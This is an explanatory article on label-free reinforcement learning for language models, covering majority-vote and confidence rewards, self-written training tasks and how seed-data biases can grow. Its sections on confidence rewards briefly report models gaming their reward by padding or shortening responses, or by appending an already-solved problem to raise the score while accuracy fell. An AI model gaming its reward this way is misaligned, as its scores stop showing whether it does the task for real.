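# Label-free reinforcement learning for language models: how unsupervised self-improvement works and how it can amplify biases in its seed data

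## What it means to train a language model without labels

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task, using a reward that contains no human-supplied answers or ratings. Ordinarily, someone has to know the correct answer to each question so that a program can grade the model's responses. Label-free methods instead usually base the reward on how closely the model's answers agree with one another or how confident the model is in them, and sometimes on the result of running code. In many of these methods, the model also writes the questions, starting from a small set that people supply. Training can then continue on questions nobody has the answers to. The danger is that the model will be rewarded for errors and biases already present in it or in the starting set, and that training will strengthen them.

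### How a reward changes the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and so to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. At each training step, the program gives the policy a prompt, samples several responses (rollouts), scores each with a number (the reward), and adjusts $\theta$ to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

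That requires some idea of what counts as a high score. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares rollouts for the same prompt with each other. Write $\bar r$ for the average reward of the $G$ rollouts in a group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of those rewards. A rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

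$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the prompt is to find the original price of a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The correct answer is $100. Of ten rollouts, three end with 100, five with 96 (from adding 20% of 80 back to 80), one with 64 and one with 400. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.53 and each wrong one about −0.65. If all ten rollouts had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the update beyond the penalty described below.

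The policy then maximizes the following objective, given here in the form that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model from before this stage of training. In practice, the program estimates the divergence from the rollouts.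 If $u$ is the reference model's probability for a rollout divided by the policy's, the estimate is $u - \log u - 1$, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

The strength of the penalty varies considerably. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question. *DeepSeek-R1* set $\beta$ to 0.001, sampled 16 responses per question, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The standard implementation of GRPO includes the penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but some recent methods, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit it. Penalizing divergence from the starting model can slow the growth of a bias that model already had, but it cannot remove the bias.

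The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* makes the related criticism that the whole family of training methods relies fully on the reward signal, even though nobody can guarantee that it is reliable.

### Verifiable rewards, and where labels run out

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the same training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, a deterministic program that checks each response, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the gold label (the true reference answer), or run code against test cases.

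In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers trained a large base model with two simple rule-based rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning in the requested format. The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit their flaws in large-scale training.

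All of this needs gold labels or tests, which are expensive in the fields where people most want better models. Fang, Liu and colleagues argue in *SeRL* (2025) that each label in fields such as clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering requires expert knowledge and a lot of time. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that once a model reaches its supervisors' level, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) likewise expect reliable ground truth to become increasingly hard to obtain as models match or pass human experts in specialized domains. This concern about future supervision is stronger for work that takes judgement to check than for work a machine can check.

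He et al. call the label-free version "unsupervised RLVR" and sort its methods by where the reward comes from. An intrinsic reward comes only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. An external reward draws on something outside the model, such as a body of text or the result of running a program, but needs no human labels.

Much of the evidence comes from outside the fields that motivate this work. Fang and colleagues simulated scarcity with 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers, rather than training on clinical or aerospace tasks. That choice is sensible, because an experimenter needs gold labels to tell whether training helped, but it means that readers have to infer from success in mathematics that the training would also work in fields where answers are less clear-cut.

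### Pass@1, pass@k and maj@k

Three measures of accuracy recur in this research. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among $k$ responses. Choosing an answer this way is also known as self-consistency.

Estimating pass@k from exactly $k$ samples gives noisy results, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

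$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem before averaging. The fraction is the probability that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. Maj@k works analogously: average the result of the vote over random subsets of size $k$. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) scores a tied vote as though the program picked one of the leading answers at random.

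We can return to the discount question and add a second one. Four of its ten rollouts are correct, and the other six each give a different wrong answer.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | maj@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount question (3 correct, 5 agree on 96) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1 | 0 |
| Second question (4 correct, 6 scattered errors) | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |

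Two questions can have the same pass@1 and pass@k, yet majority voting can get one right and the other wrong, depending on whether the wrong answers agree. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that picks the best of $k$ samples. Maj@k is the score when the most common answer is chosen instead. The gap between the two scores comes from questions where the model sampled a correct answer but voting did not select it. More sampling does not close this gap. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found that pass@k kept rising with $k$, while voting on the MATH problems had already reached 97% of its large-$k$ accuracy at 64 samples.

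These measures also help show what reinforcement learning does even when the labels are correct. *DeepSeekMath* reported that its training raised maj@k but not pass@k, which suggests that it made correct answers more frequent without making new problems solvable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared several model families at large $k$ and concluded that the reasoning paths of RLVR-trained models were already present in their base models. On some problems, the base model could still find a correct path that the trained model had lost. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training fails to add new reasoning paths because a question with no correct rollout provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. It proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit, which it therefore treats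 as a property of the standard recipe rather than of reinforcement learning itself.

Fang and colleagues inferred from this debate that if training with gold labels turns pass@k into pass@1, then training on majority votes might turn maj@k into pass@1, so that one response does as well as a vote among many. That would work well on the second question in the table, but on the discount question it would turn a model that is right 30% of the time into one that is always wrong.

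### Seed data, and three things called bias

Seed data is the small starting set of tasks or examples from which a self-training loop generates more. The 500 MATH problems that Fang and colleagues used are a typical case. Their model wrote new problems after seeing a few examples in its prompt, some from the seed set and some from its own recent output. The researchers kept including seed problems so that the new problems would follow the same distribution as the seed set, including any regularities that nobody intended.

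The word "bias" covers at least three different things here, and evidence about one says little about the others.

*Systematically wrong beliefs* are errors that a model makes consistently. An example is adding 20% to undo a 20% discount. The model would make the same mistake on questions about tax, population decline and share prices, and a vote among its answers could pick the wrong one every time. Experimenters can measure these errors directly with gold labels.

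*Spurious patterns in the form or topic of tasks* are in the questions, so they can occur even when all the answers are correct. If every percentage problem in a seed set involved shopping and had a whole-number answer, a model could learn to round its answers to whole numbers and still score well on the seed set and on tasks generated to resemble it. The errors would appear only on tasks without the pattern.

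*Social or political leanings* are tendencies such as assuming that a nurse is a woman, or answering policy questions from one party's standpoint. The questions that reveal them often have no gold label. A model's leanings could also shift considerably without lowering its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, so detecting the shift takes a separate test designed for it.

Human labels contain many mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* notes that around 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully prepared set of human judgements on steps in mathematical solutions, are wrong. The more correlated such mistakes are, the more damage they do, because a shared error pushes the model in the same direction on many prompts, while random, independent errors push it in different directions.

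Rewards are also more accurate when the wrong answers to a single question vary. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) measured this on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model. At the start of training, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those a gold label would have given. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them differed from the wrong majority answer too, and so correctly earned zero. In the discount question, the wrong answers mostly agree. With 96 treated as the correct answer, only two of the ten rollouts (the 64 and the 400) get the right reward. Training can therefore tolerate a low rate of correct labels as long as the wrong answers rarely agree with one another.

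### From pseudo-labels to rewards

Training a model on its own guesses is much older than today's language models. He et al. trace confidence-based rewards to work on classifiers, including entropy minimization (2004) and pseudo-labelling (2013). Entropy minimization trains a classifier to make more confident predictions on unlabelled data, while pseudo-labelling treats the classifier's confident predictions as true labels for further training. Both methods rely on the assumption that the boundary between two classes runs through regions with few examples, so a confident prediction is probably correct.

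In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to reasoning in PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. For each training question, they sampled 32 chains of reasoning, took the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label, and fine-tuned the model on every chain that reached it. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy with voting among samples rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Accuracy with a single response rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, just short of the voting accuracy before training. They also had the model write its own training questions from ten real ones. Training on these gave 66.2% with a single response and 78.1% with voting, roughly half the improvement from the real training questions.

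The method worked because, on the GSM8K training questions, larger majorities were more likely to be correct. Wrong majorities tended to be small, so they contributed few reasoning chains to the training set. This finding covers one model on one kind of problem. When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, the wrong majority is large, and the same procedure fills the training set with errors.

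Reinforcement learning without labels also predates 2025. *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a frozen copy of the model to score the answers of the copy in training, and PPO with a KL penalty to raise those scores. It reported a 5.6% gain in answer accuracy on reasoning tasks, using small models of 80 million to 780 million parameters.

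In 2025 several groups used these signals in the reinforcement learning methods that had recently worked with verifiable rewards. Zuo and colleagues replaced the gold label with the majority answer and left the rest of GRPO unchanged. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 questions, without their answers, raised its accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's average single-response accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy (maj@k). Zuo and colleagues had expected the starting model's maj@k to be a ceiling, as it roughly had been for Huang and colleagues.

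Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that the labels change during training. Huang and colleagues took one vote among the model's answers to create labels, then fine-tuned on them. Zuo and colleagues' newer method takes a new vote at every step using the current policy's answers, so a better policy produces better labels, which improve the policy further. Fang and colleagues also had their model rewrite the questions as it trained.

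A second difference is that GRPO pushes down the probability of minority answers, whereas fine-tuning on majority answers only leaves them out of the training set. This happens because GRPO's formula gives minority answers a negative advantage. In the discount example, the five rollouts that say 96 each get an advantage of +1, and the other five, including the three that are right, each get −1. The correct answer is then less likely to appear in the next vote on that question.

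## Rewards computed from the model's own answers

The reward that Zuo and colleagues use depends on one property of a response: whether its final answer is the most common one in the group. They call their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, a training step runs as follows:

1. The program samples 64 responses from the current policy.
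2. It extracts the final answer from each response.
3. It counts the answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
4. It gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. It keeps 32 of the 64 responses, computes their advantages and updates the policy with GRPO. Training on only half of the responses saves computation, while the vote still has the benefit of all 64.

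In symbols, if the $N$ responses end in the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the pseudo-label $\hat a$ and the rewards are

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. "Majority" is a loose word for this. The winning answer needs more votes than any other answer, but it doesn't need more than half of them.

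### One vote, two possible truths

Suppose eight rollouts answer a question. Five give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. 12 wins the vote, so the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625\times0.375}\approx0.48$. The table compares the resulting advantages with those a gold label would produce.

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from a gold label of 12 | Advantage from a gold label of 15 |
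|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If 12 is right, the update is the same as it would be with a gold label. If 15 is right, seven of the eight rewards are wrong, and training makes the five wrong responses more probable while penalizing the two correct ones as heavily as the 9.

Now suppose that after more training, seven of eight rollouts end in 12. Accuracy on this question has risen from 62.5% to 87.5% if 12 is right, but has fallen from 25% to 12.5% at best if 15 is right. The mean reward has risen from 0.625 to 0.875 in both cases, so someone watching only the reward could not tell which case held. Once all eight rollouts end in 12, the question has no further effect on the reward part of the update, and 15 is likely to return only if training on other questions brings it back.

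How often the vote is right depends on which answer the model is most likely to give. *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* (2025) uses the textbook case of a yes-or-no question that each response answers correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number $n$ of responses, the vote is correct with probability

$$\sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

With nine responses and $p=0.6$, the majority vote is correct with probability 0.73. With $p=0.4$, the probability is 0.27, so voting does worse than a single response. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote with a probability below one half, as long as it is more probable than each of the others. *Label-free steering* (2026) shows that the chance of a wrong vote then falls exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. When a wrong answer is the most probable one, extra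 rollouts make a wrong vote more likely. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this happens especially on complex reasoning tasks, where the majority may reflect a systematic error.

Voting also works only on tasks where a program can extract a final answer and decide whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays, legal arguments or code.

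### TTRL's results

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark, then measured pass@1 on that same benchmark, averaging over 16 responses per question. The table gives accuracy before and after training, in percent. AMC is another American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

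| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

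These large gains in mathematics extend beyond the questions used for training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one benchmark, its accuracy on the others rose too. Its results also came close to those of reinforcement learning on the same test questions with gold labels. The method did little for some weaker models on hard questions. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, for example, went from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

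The gains on GPQA are much smaller, probably in part because the models lack the scientific knowledge. The multiple-choice format may also contribute, because wrong responses can't spread over many answers when a question has only a few options. A wrong majority therefore tends to be larger, which makes more of the rewards wrong.

Some of the improvement in mathematics probably doesn't come from better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those at the middle level, which is odd if difficulty was what limited it. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or fragments of words), against a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose less, from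 22.3% to 39.2%. The shorter responses and larger gain on the easiest problems suggest that, before training, the model could often solve an easy problem but failed to finish or to present its answer properly.

Better formatting and shorter responses can raise the accuracy of a single response, but they do less to explain a change in the vote. Zuo and colleagues had expected the accuracy of the initial vote to be the upper limit for TTRL. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% after TTRL, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Even the average single response was then more accurate than the initial vote.

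This is puzzling because a vote only identifies the answer that the model already gives most often, not whether that answer is right. When a wrong answer gets the most votes, as when 15 is the right answer in the example above, the reward makes the right answer less likely, so the vote should stay wrong. Yet a rise of 18.8 points on 500 questions means that the vote went from wrong to right on at least 94 of them, and on those questions TTRL would have begun by rewarding a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gain to the model using the same parameters for all questions, so that training on one question changes its answers to others.

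### Agreement in meaning

A majority vote treats every losing answer alike. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a graded version, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which also works on answers that differ in wording. The program sorts the $G$ responses to a question into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each response with its cluster's share of the group:

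$$r_i=\frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

Here $C(y_i)$ is the cluster that contains response $y_i$. For mathematics, text-matching rules are enough to form the clusters. For free-form answers, EMPO uses a small language model to judge whether one response implies another. It puts two responses in the same cluster if each implies the other.

In the eight-rollout example, each answer of 12 gets a reward of 0.625, each 15 gets 0.25, and the single 9 gets 0.125. The advantages are then +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. Even if 15 is right, EMPO pushes it down, though less strongly than 9.

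The method takes its name from semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the responses spread over different meanings:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{|C_j|}{G}$$

$H$ is zero when all responses agree. It is about 0.90 in the example and would be 2.08 if all eight answers differed. EMPO trains only on questions for which $H$ lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold removes questions whose answers are too varied to trust, and the lower one removes those on which the model's answers already nearly always agree, where more training risks overconfidence. If the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, $H$ may fall below the lower threshold and EMPO will skip the question, but it still trains on questions where a wrong answer is only moderately common.

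Zhang and colleagues kept their training questions separate from the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. After training on free-form questions from physics, economics, the social sciences and other fields, Qwen2.5-7B went from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The second experiment relied partly on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers removed questions that drew very long responses from it, which left an easier training set. Because MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, the result is also only indirect evidence about the quality of free-form answers.

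He and colleagues list several relatives of these rewards. One of them, Co-Reward, adds a second vote on a reworded version of the question:

$$r_i=\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a_{\text{original}}]+\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a_{\text{reworded}}]$$

Rewording the question should help against errors that depend on a particular phrasing, but a misconception that survives the rewording will still produce the majority answer for both versions. All of these methods assume that answers are more likely to be correct when independent samples agree on them. However, the samples are independent only in that they are drawn separately. They come from the same model, so they share its mistaken beliefs.

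### Confidence in a single response

Other rewards use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. Let a response consist of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, let $p_t$ be the model's next-token probability distribution at position $t$, and let $V$ be its vocabulary size.

*Self-certainty* is the reward in Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It measures how far each $p_t$ is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

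$$r_{\text{cert}}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

*Token-level entropy* measures how spread out each distribution is, and the reward is its negative, so that a narrower distribution scores higher:

$$r_{\text{token}}=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}H(p_t),\qquad H(p_t)=-\sum_{v=1}^{V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

*Sequence-level entropy* uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote, and *sequence probability* multiplies those probabilities together:

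$$r_{\text{seq}}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t(y_t),\qquad r_{\text{prob}}=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t(y_t)$$

Another variant, *probability disparity*, is the difference in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens, computed only over the tokens of the final answer.

These formulas all reward confidence, but they can rank the same responses differently. In a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token 97% probability and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. If it instead gives two tokens 49.99% each and the other two 0.01% each, entropy rises to 0.70, which indicates less confidence, but self-certainty also rises, to 3.57, which indicates more. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens.

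Sequence probability also depends on length. A 20-token response with a probability of 0.95 per token has a sequence probability of 0.36, while a 200-token response with 0.99 per token has only 0.13. Sequence probability therefore favours the short response, even though the model was less sure of each token in it. Averaging the log probabilities of the tokens reverses the ranking, but a model can raise that average by padding its response with text that is easy to predict. He et al. saw models exploit both measures, by shortening responses or padding them, in training runs that eventually collapsed.

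Except for probability disparity, these rewards do not need a final answer, so in principle they can be used for any task with a text response, including code. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH's 7,500 training problems and compared self-certainty with gold labels and majority vote. The table gives percent accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

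| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Gold labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

In mathematics, the vote did about as well as gold labels, and self-certainty did slightly worse. Only self-certainty improved the model's programming. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because it rewards the whole response rather than just the result, and the model did learn to write out its reasoning before its code. As with TTRL, some gains have a simpler explanation. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, largely because it had initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

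Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current policy. When Zhao and colleagues computed it with a fixed copy of the starting model instead, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy prevented this exploit in their runs.

All these rewards assume that a model is more confident when it is right. This is partly true, but confidence seems to be a weaker guide than agreement. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* found in 2022 that choosing the most common answer to MATH problems worked much better than choosing the response with the highest log-probability. In a similar comparison by Wilson and colleagues on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the responses. Rewarding the answer with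 the highest combined self-certainty gave the wrong reward to 23.3%, which was worse than rewarding the answer of a response picked at random (18.9%). Intuitor gives graded scores rather than rewards of 0 or 1, so it has no directly comparable error rate.

The link also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that rewards computed from a model's own outputs led to general improvement in Qwen models on mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong. Llama models did not generalize in any of the domains tested. This is compatible with Llama's gains in the TTRL table, because those gains were measured on the training questions.

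### The model as its own judge

A model can also read a response and grade it. The reward is then a score $s$ that the program extracts from the model's written judgement:

$$r(x,y)=s,\qquad s\sim\pi_{\text{judge}}(\cdot\mid\text{grading instructions},x,y)$$

The judge $\pi_{\text{judge}}$ may be the current policy or a frozen copy, as in Pang et al. (2023). This reward suits the widest range of tasks because the grading instructions can cover the clarity of an essay as well as the result of a calculation.

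Using the model as its own judge assumes that it can recognize a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. If so, the judge can reward a correct answer even when it is in the minority. In the eight-rollout example with 15 as the right answer, a judge that accepts the two 15s and rejects the rest gives the same advantages as a gold label. Wu, Tan and colleagues observed in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority, and they added self-reflection to TTRL with such cases in mind. But if the belief that led the model to answer 12 also leads it to approve of 12, the judge rewards the same wrong answer as the vote. Any other preference the judge has also affects the reward.

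### Intrinsic and external rewards

He et al. class rewards based on agreement ("ensemble-based") and rewards based on confidence ("certainty-based") as intrinsic. The rewards they class as external come either from unlabelled text, for instance by checking a model's prediction of the next words in a real document, or from problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find.

Integration is a good example of the latter. Finding a function whose derivative is $xe^x$ takes some skill, but a program can check a proposed answer by comparing its derivative with $xe^x$ at several points. Suppose five rollouts propose $(x+1)e^x$, which is wrong, two propose the correct $(x-1)e^x$, and one proposes another wrong answer. A vote would reward the five. The check gives them 0 because at $x=1$ the derivative of their answer is 8.15, while $xe^x$ is 2.72. It rewards the two correct rollouts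 because the derivative of $(x-1)e^x$ matches $xe^x$ at every point. The check doesn't need an answer supplied by a person, and its result doesn't depend on how many rollouts agree.

He et al. expect external rewards to scale better because a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as the model's outputs become more sophisticated. They also classify self-verification as external because they consider checking easier than solving. That classification holds when the model checks its answer by running a program or substituting numbers into an equation. If the model only rereads its answer, its verdict uses no information from outside the model, so for tracing bias it belongs with the intrinsic rewards.

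Even a perfect external check verifies only the property it tests. The integration check would catch a systematically wrong belief about derivatives, but not a spurious pattern in the training problems' form.

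## Training on tasks the model writes for itself

Each of these rewards needs questions, and in many label-free methods the model writes them too. A proposer writes tasks and a solver answers them, and often one model plays both roles. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formalizes this loop. The proposer samples a task from a prompt template, a program computes the answer key, and a pass/fail test called a data gate determines whether the task enters the training pool. The solver then learns to answer the tasks in the pool, while the proposer learns to write tasks that the current solver finds hard.

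### SeRL step by step

The method that Fang and colleagues introduced, SeRL, rewards only the solver. It starts from 500 MATH problems without their answers, sampled evenly across the difficulty levels. One round of training covers 7,500 new problems, 16 at a time:

1. The program builds a prompt from eight example problems. Two come from the 500 seeds and six from problems the model wrote earlier. The instructions tell the model to act as a mathematics teacher and write a ninth problem without solving it.
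2. The model answers each new problem 16 times, and a vote picks the pseudo-label, with ties going to the shorter answer. Filters on wording, length and level of agreement remove some problems.
3. The program computes majority-vote rewards, as in TTRL, and updates the model with Reinforce++, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with those of the whole batch instead of only those for the same problem.
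4. The new problems join the stock of examples, and the updated model writes the next batch.

A pattern in the seeds can pass into a new problem directly, because two of the eight examples are seeds. It can also arrive second-hand, because the other six are imitations of seeds or imitations of those imitations. Suppose that a share $s$ of the seeds are set in a shop, and that the model writes shop problems at $a$ times the rate at which they appear in its prompt. Ignoring the filters, the share $g$ of shop problems among the generated ones settles where

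$$g=a\left(\tfrac14 s+\tfrac34 g\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{a\,s}{4-3a}$$

If $a=1$, the generated problems keep the same share as the seeds. If 20% of the seeds are set in a shop and $a=1.2$, the share of shop problems rises to 60%, compared with 24% when prompts are built only from seeds. With $a=0.8$, it falls to 10%, compared with 16% for seed-only prompts. These values of $a$ are invented to show how a mild preference can compound when a model keeps imitating its own output.

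Training on the answers can also amplify bias, because the majority vote can reward a mistake that most responses to a problem about a shop share. The model uses the same parameters to write the next problems, so this training can change those problems even though they receive no reward themselves. Fang and colleagues warn that such loops may amplify biases in the seed data. They compared their generated problems with the seeds in length, quality, difficulty and diversity, but did not trace any particular bias from the seeds into the trained model.

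### SeRL compared with gold labels

The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500. The run with gold labels used MATH's 7,500 training problems.

| Model | Start | SeRL, round 1 | SeRL, round 2 | SeRL, round 3 | Gold labels, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 74.8 |

After three rounds, SeRL outperforms training on gold labels for both models, but it has also had three times as much training. After one round of each method, SeRL performs slightly worse.

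Another run helps separate the effect of majority voting from that of the generated questions. When Fang and colleagues applied it to the 7,500 real problems for one round, the two models reached 49.8% and 75.4%, about the same as with gold labels. Both scores are 1.2 points above SeRL's first round. Replacing real questions with generated ones may therefore have lowered the scores slightly, although 1.2 points is only six of the 500 test problems and could be due to chance.

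SeRL was tested mainly on mathematics, but also on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Starting from 500 MedQA questions, it raised LLaMA's accuracy from 53.4% to 56.9% and Qwen's from 58.2% to 59.1%. Training on 10,200 labelled questions gave slightly higher scores, 57.2% and 59.4%. These results are encouraging for a specialized field, but exam questions have a single correct answer, unlike many clinical decisions.

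SeRL's gains levelled off after the third round, and after six rounds the models scored 52.0% and 76.1%. Their maj@16 on MATH-500 did not keep rising either. Fang and colleagues treat maj@16 as a practical ceiling for pass@1, so they conclude that training made the models' existing abilities more reliable without extending them. TTRL did raise majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500, but the two findings are compatible because TTRL trained on the benchmark's own questions and started from a different kind of model. SeRL's models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have left less to gain.

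### Rewarding the proposer

Other methods from 2025 train the proposer as well. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) took answer keys from majority votes. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) obtained them by running code. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu et al., 2025) used a scoring model instead, since its open-ended requests have no answer key.

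In the table, $p$ is the share of the solver's responses that match the answer key. The formulas leave out penalties for badly formatted output.

| Method | Proposer's reward for a task | Answer key | Seed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | $\max\left(0,\ 1-2\lvert p-\tfrac12\rvert-c\right)$ | Most frequent of 10 answers | None |
| Self-Questioning | 1 if the answers neither all agree nor all differ, otherwise 0 | Most frequent of 4 answers; for programming, tests written by the proposer | None |
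| Absolute Zero | $1-p$ if $0<p<1$, otherwise 0 | Result of running a program | One program |
| Language Self-Play | $-\bar R+\bar Q$ | None; a reward model scores responses | None |

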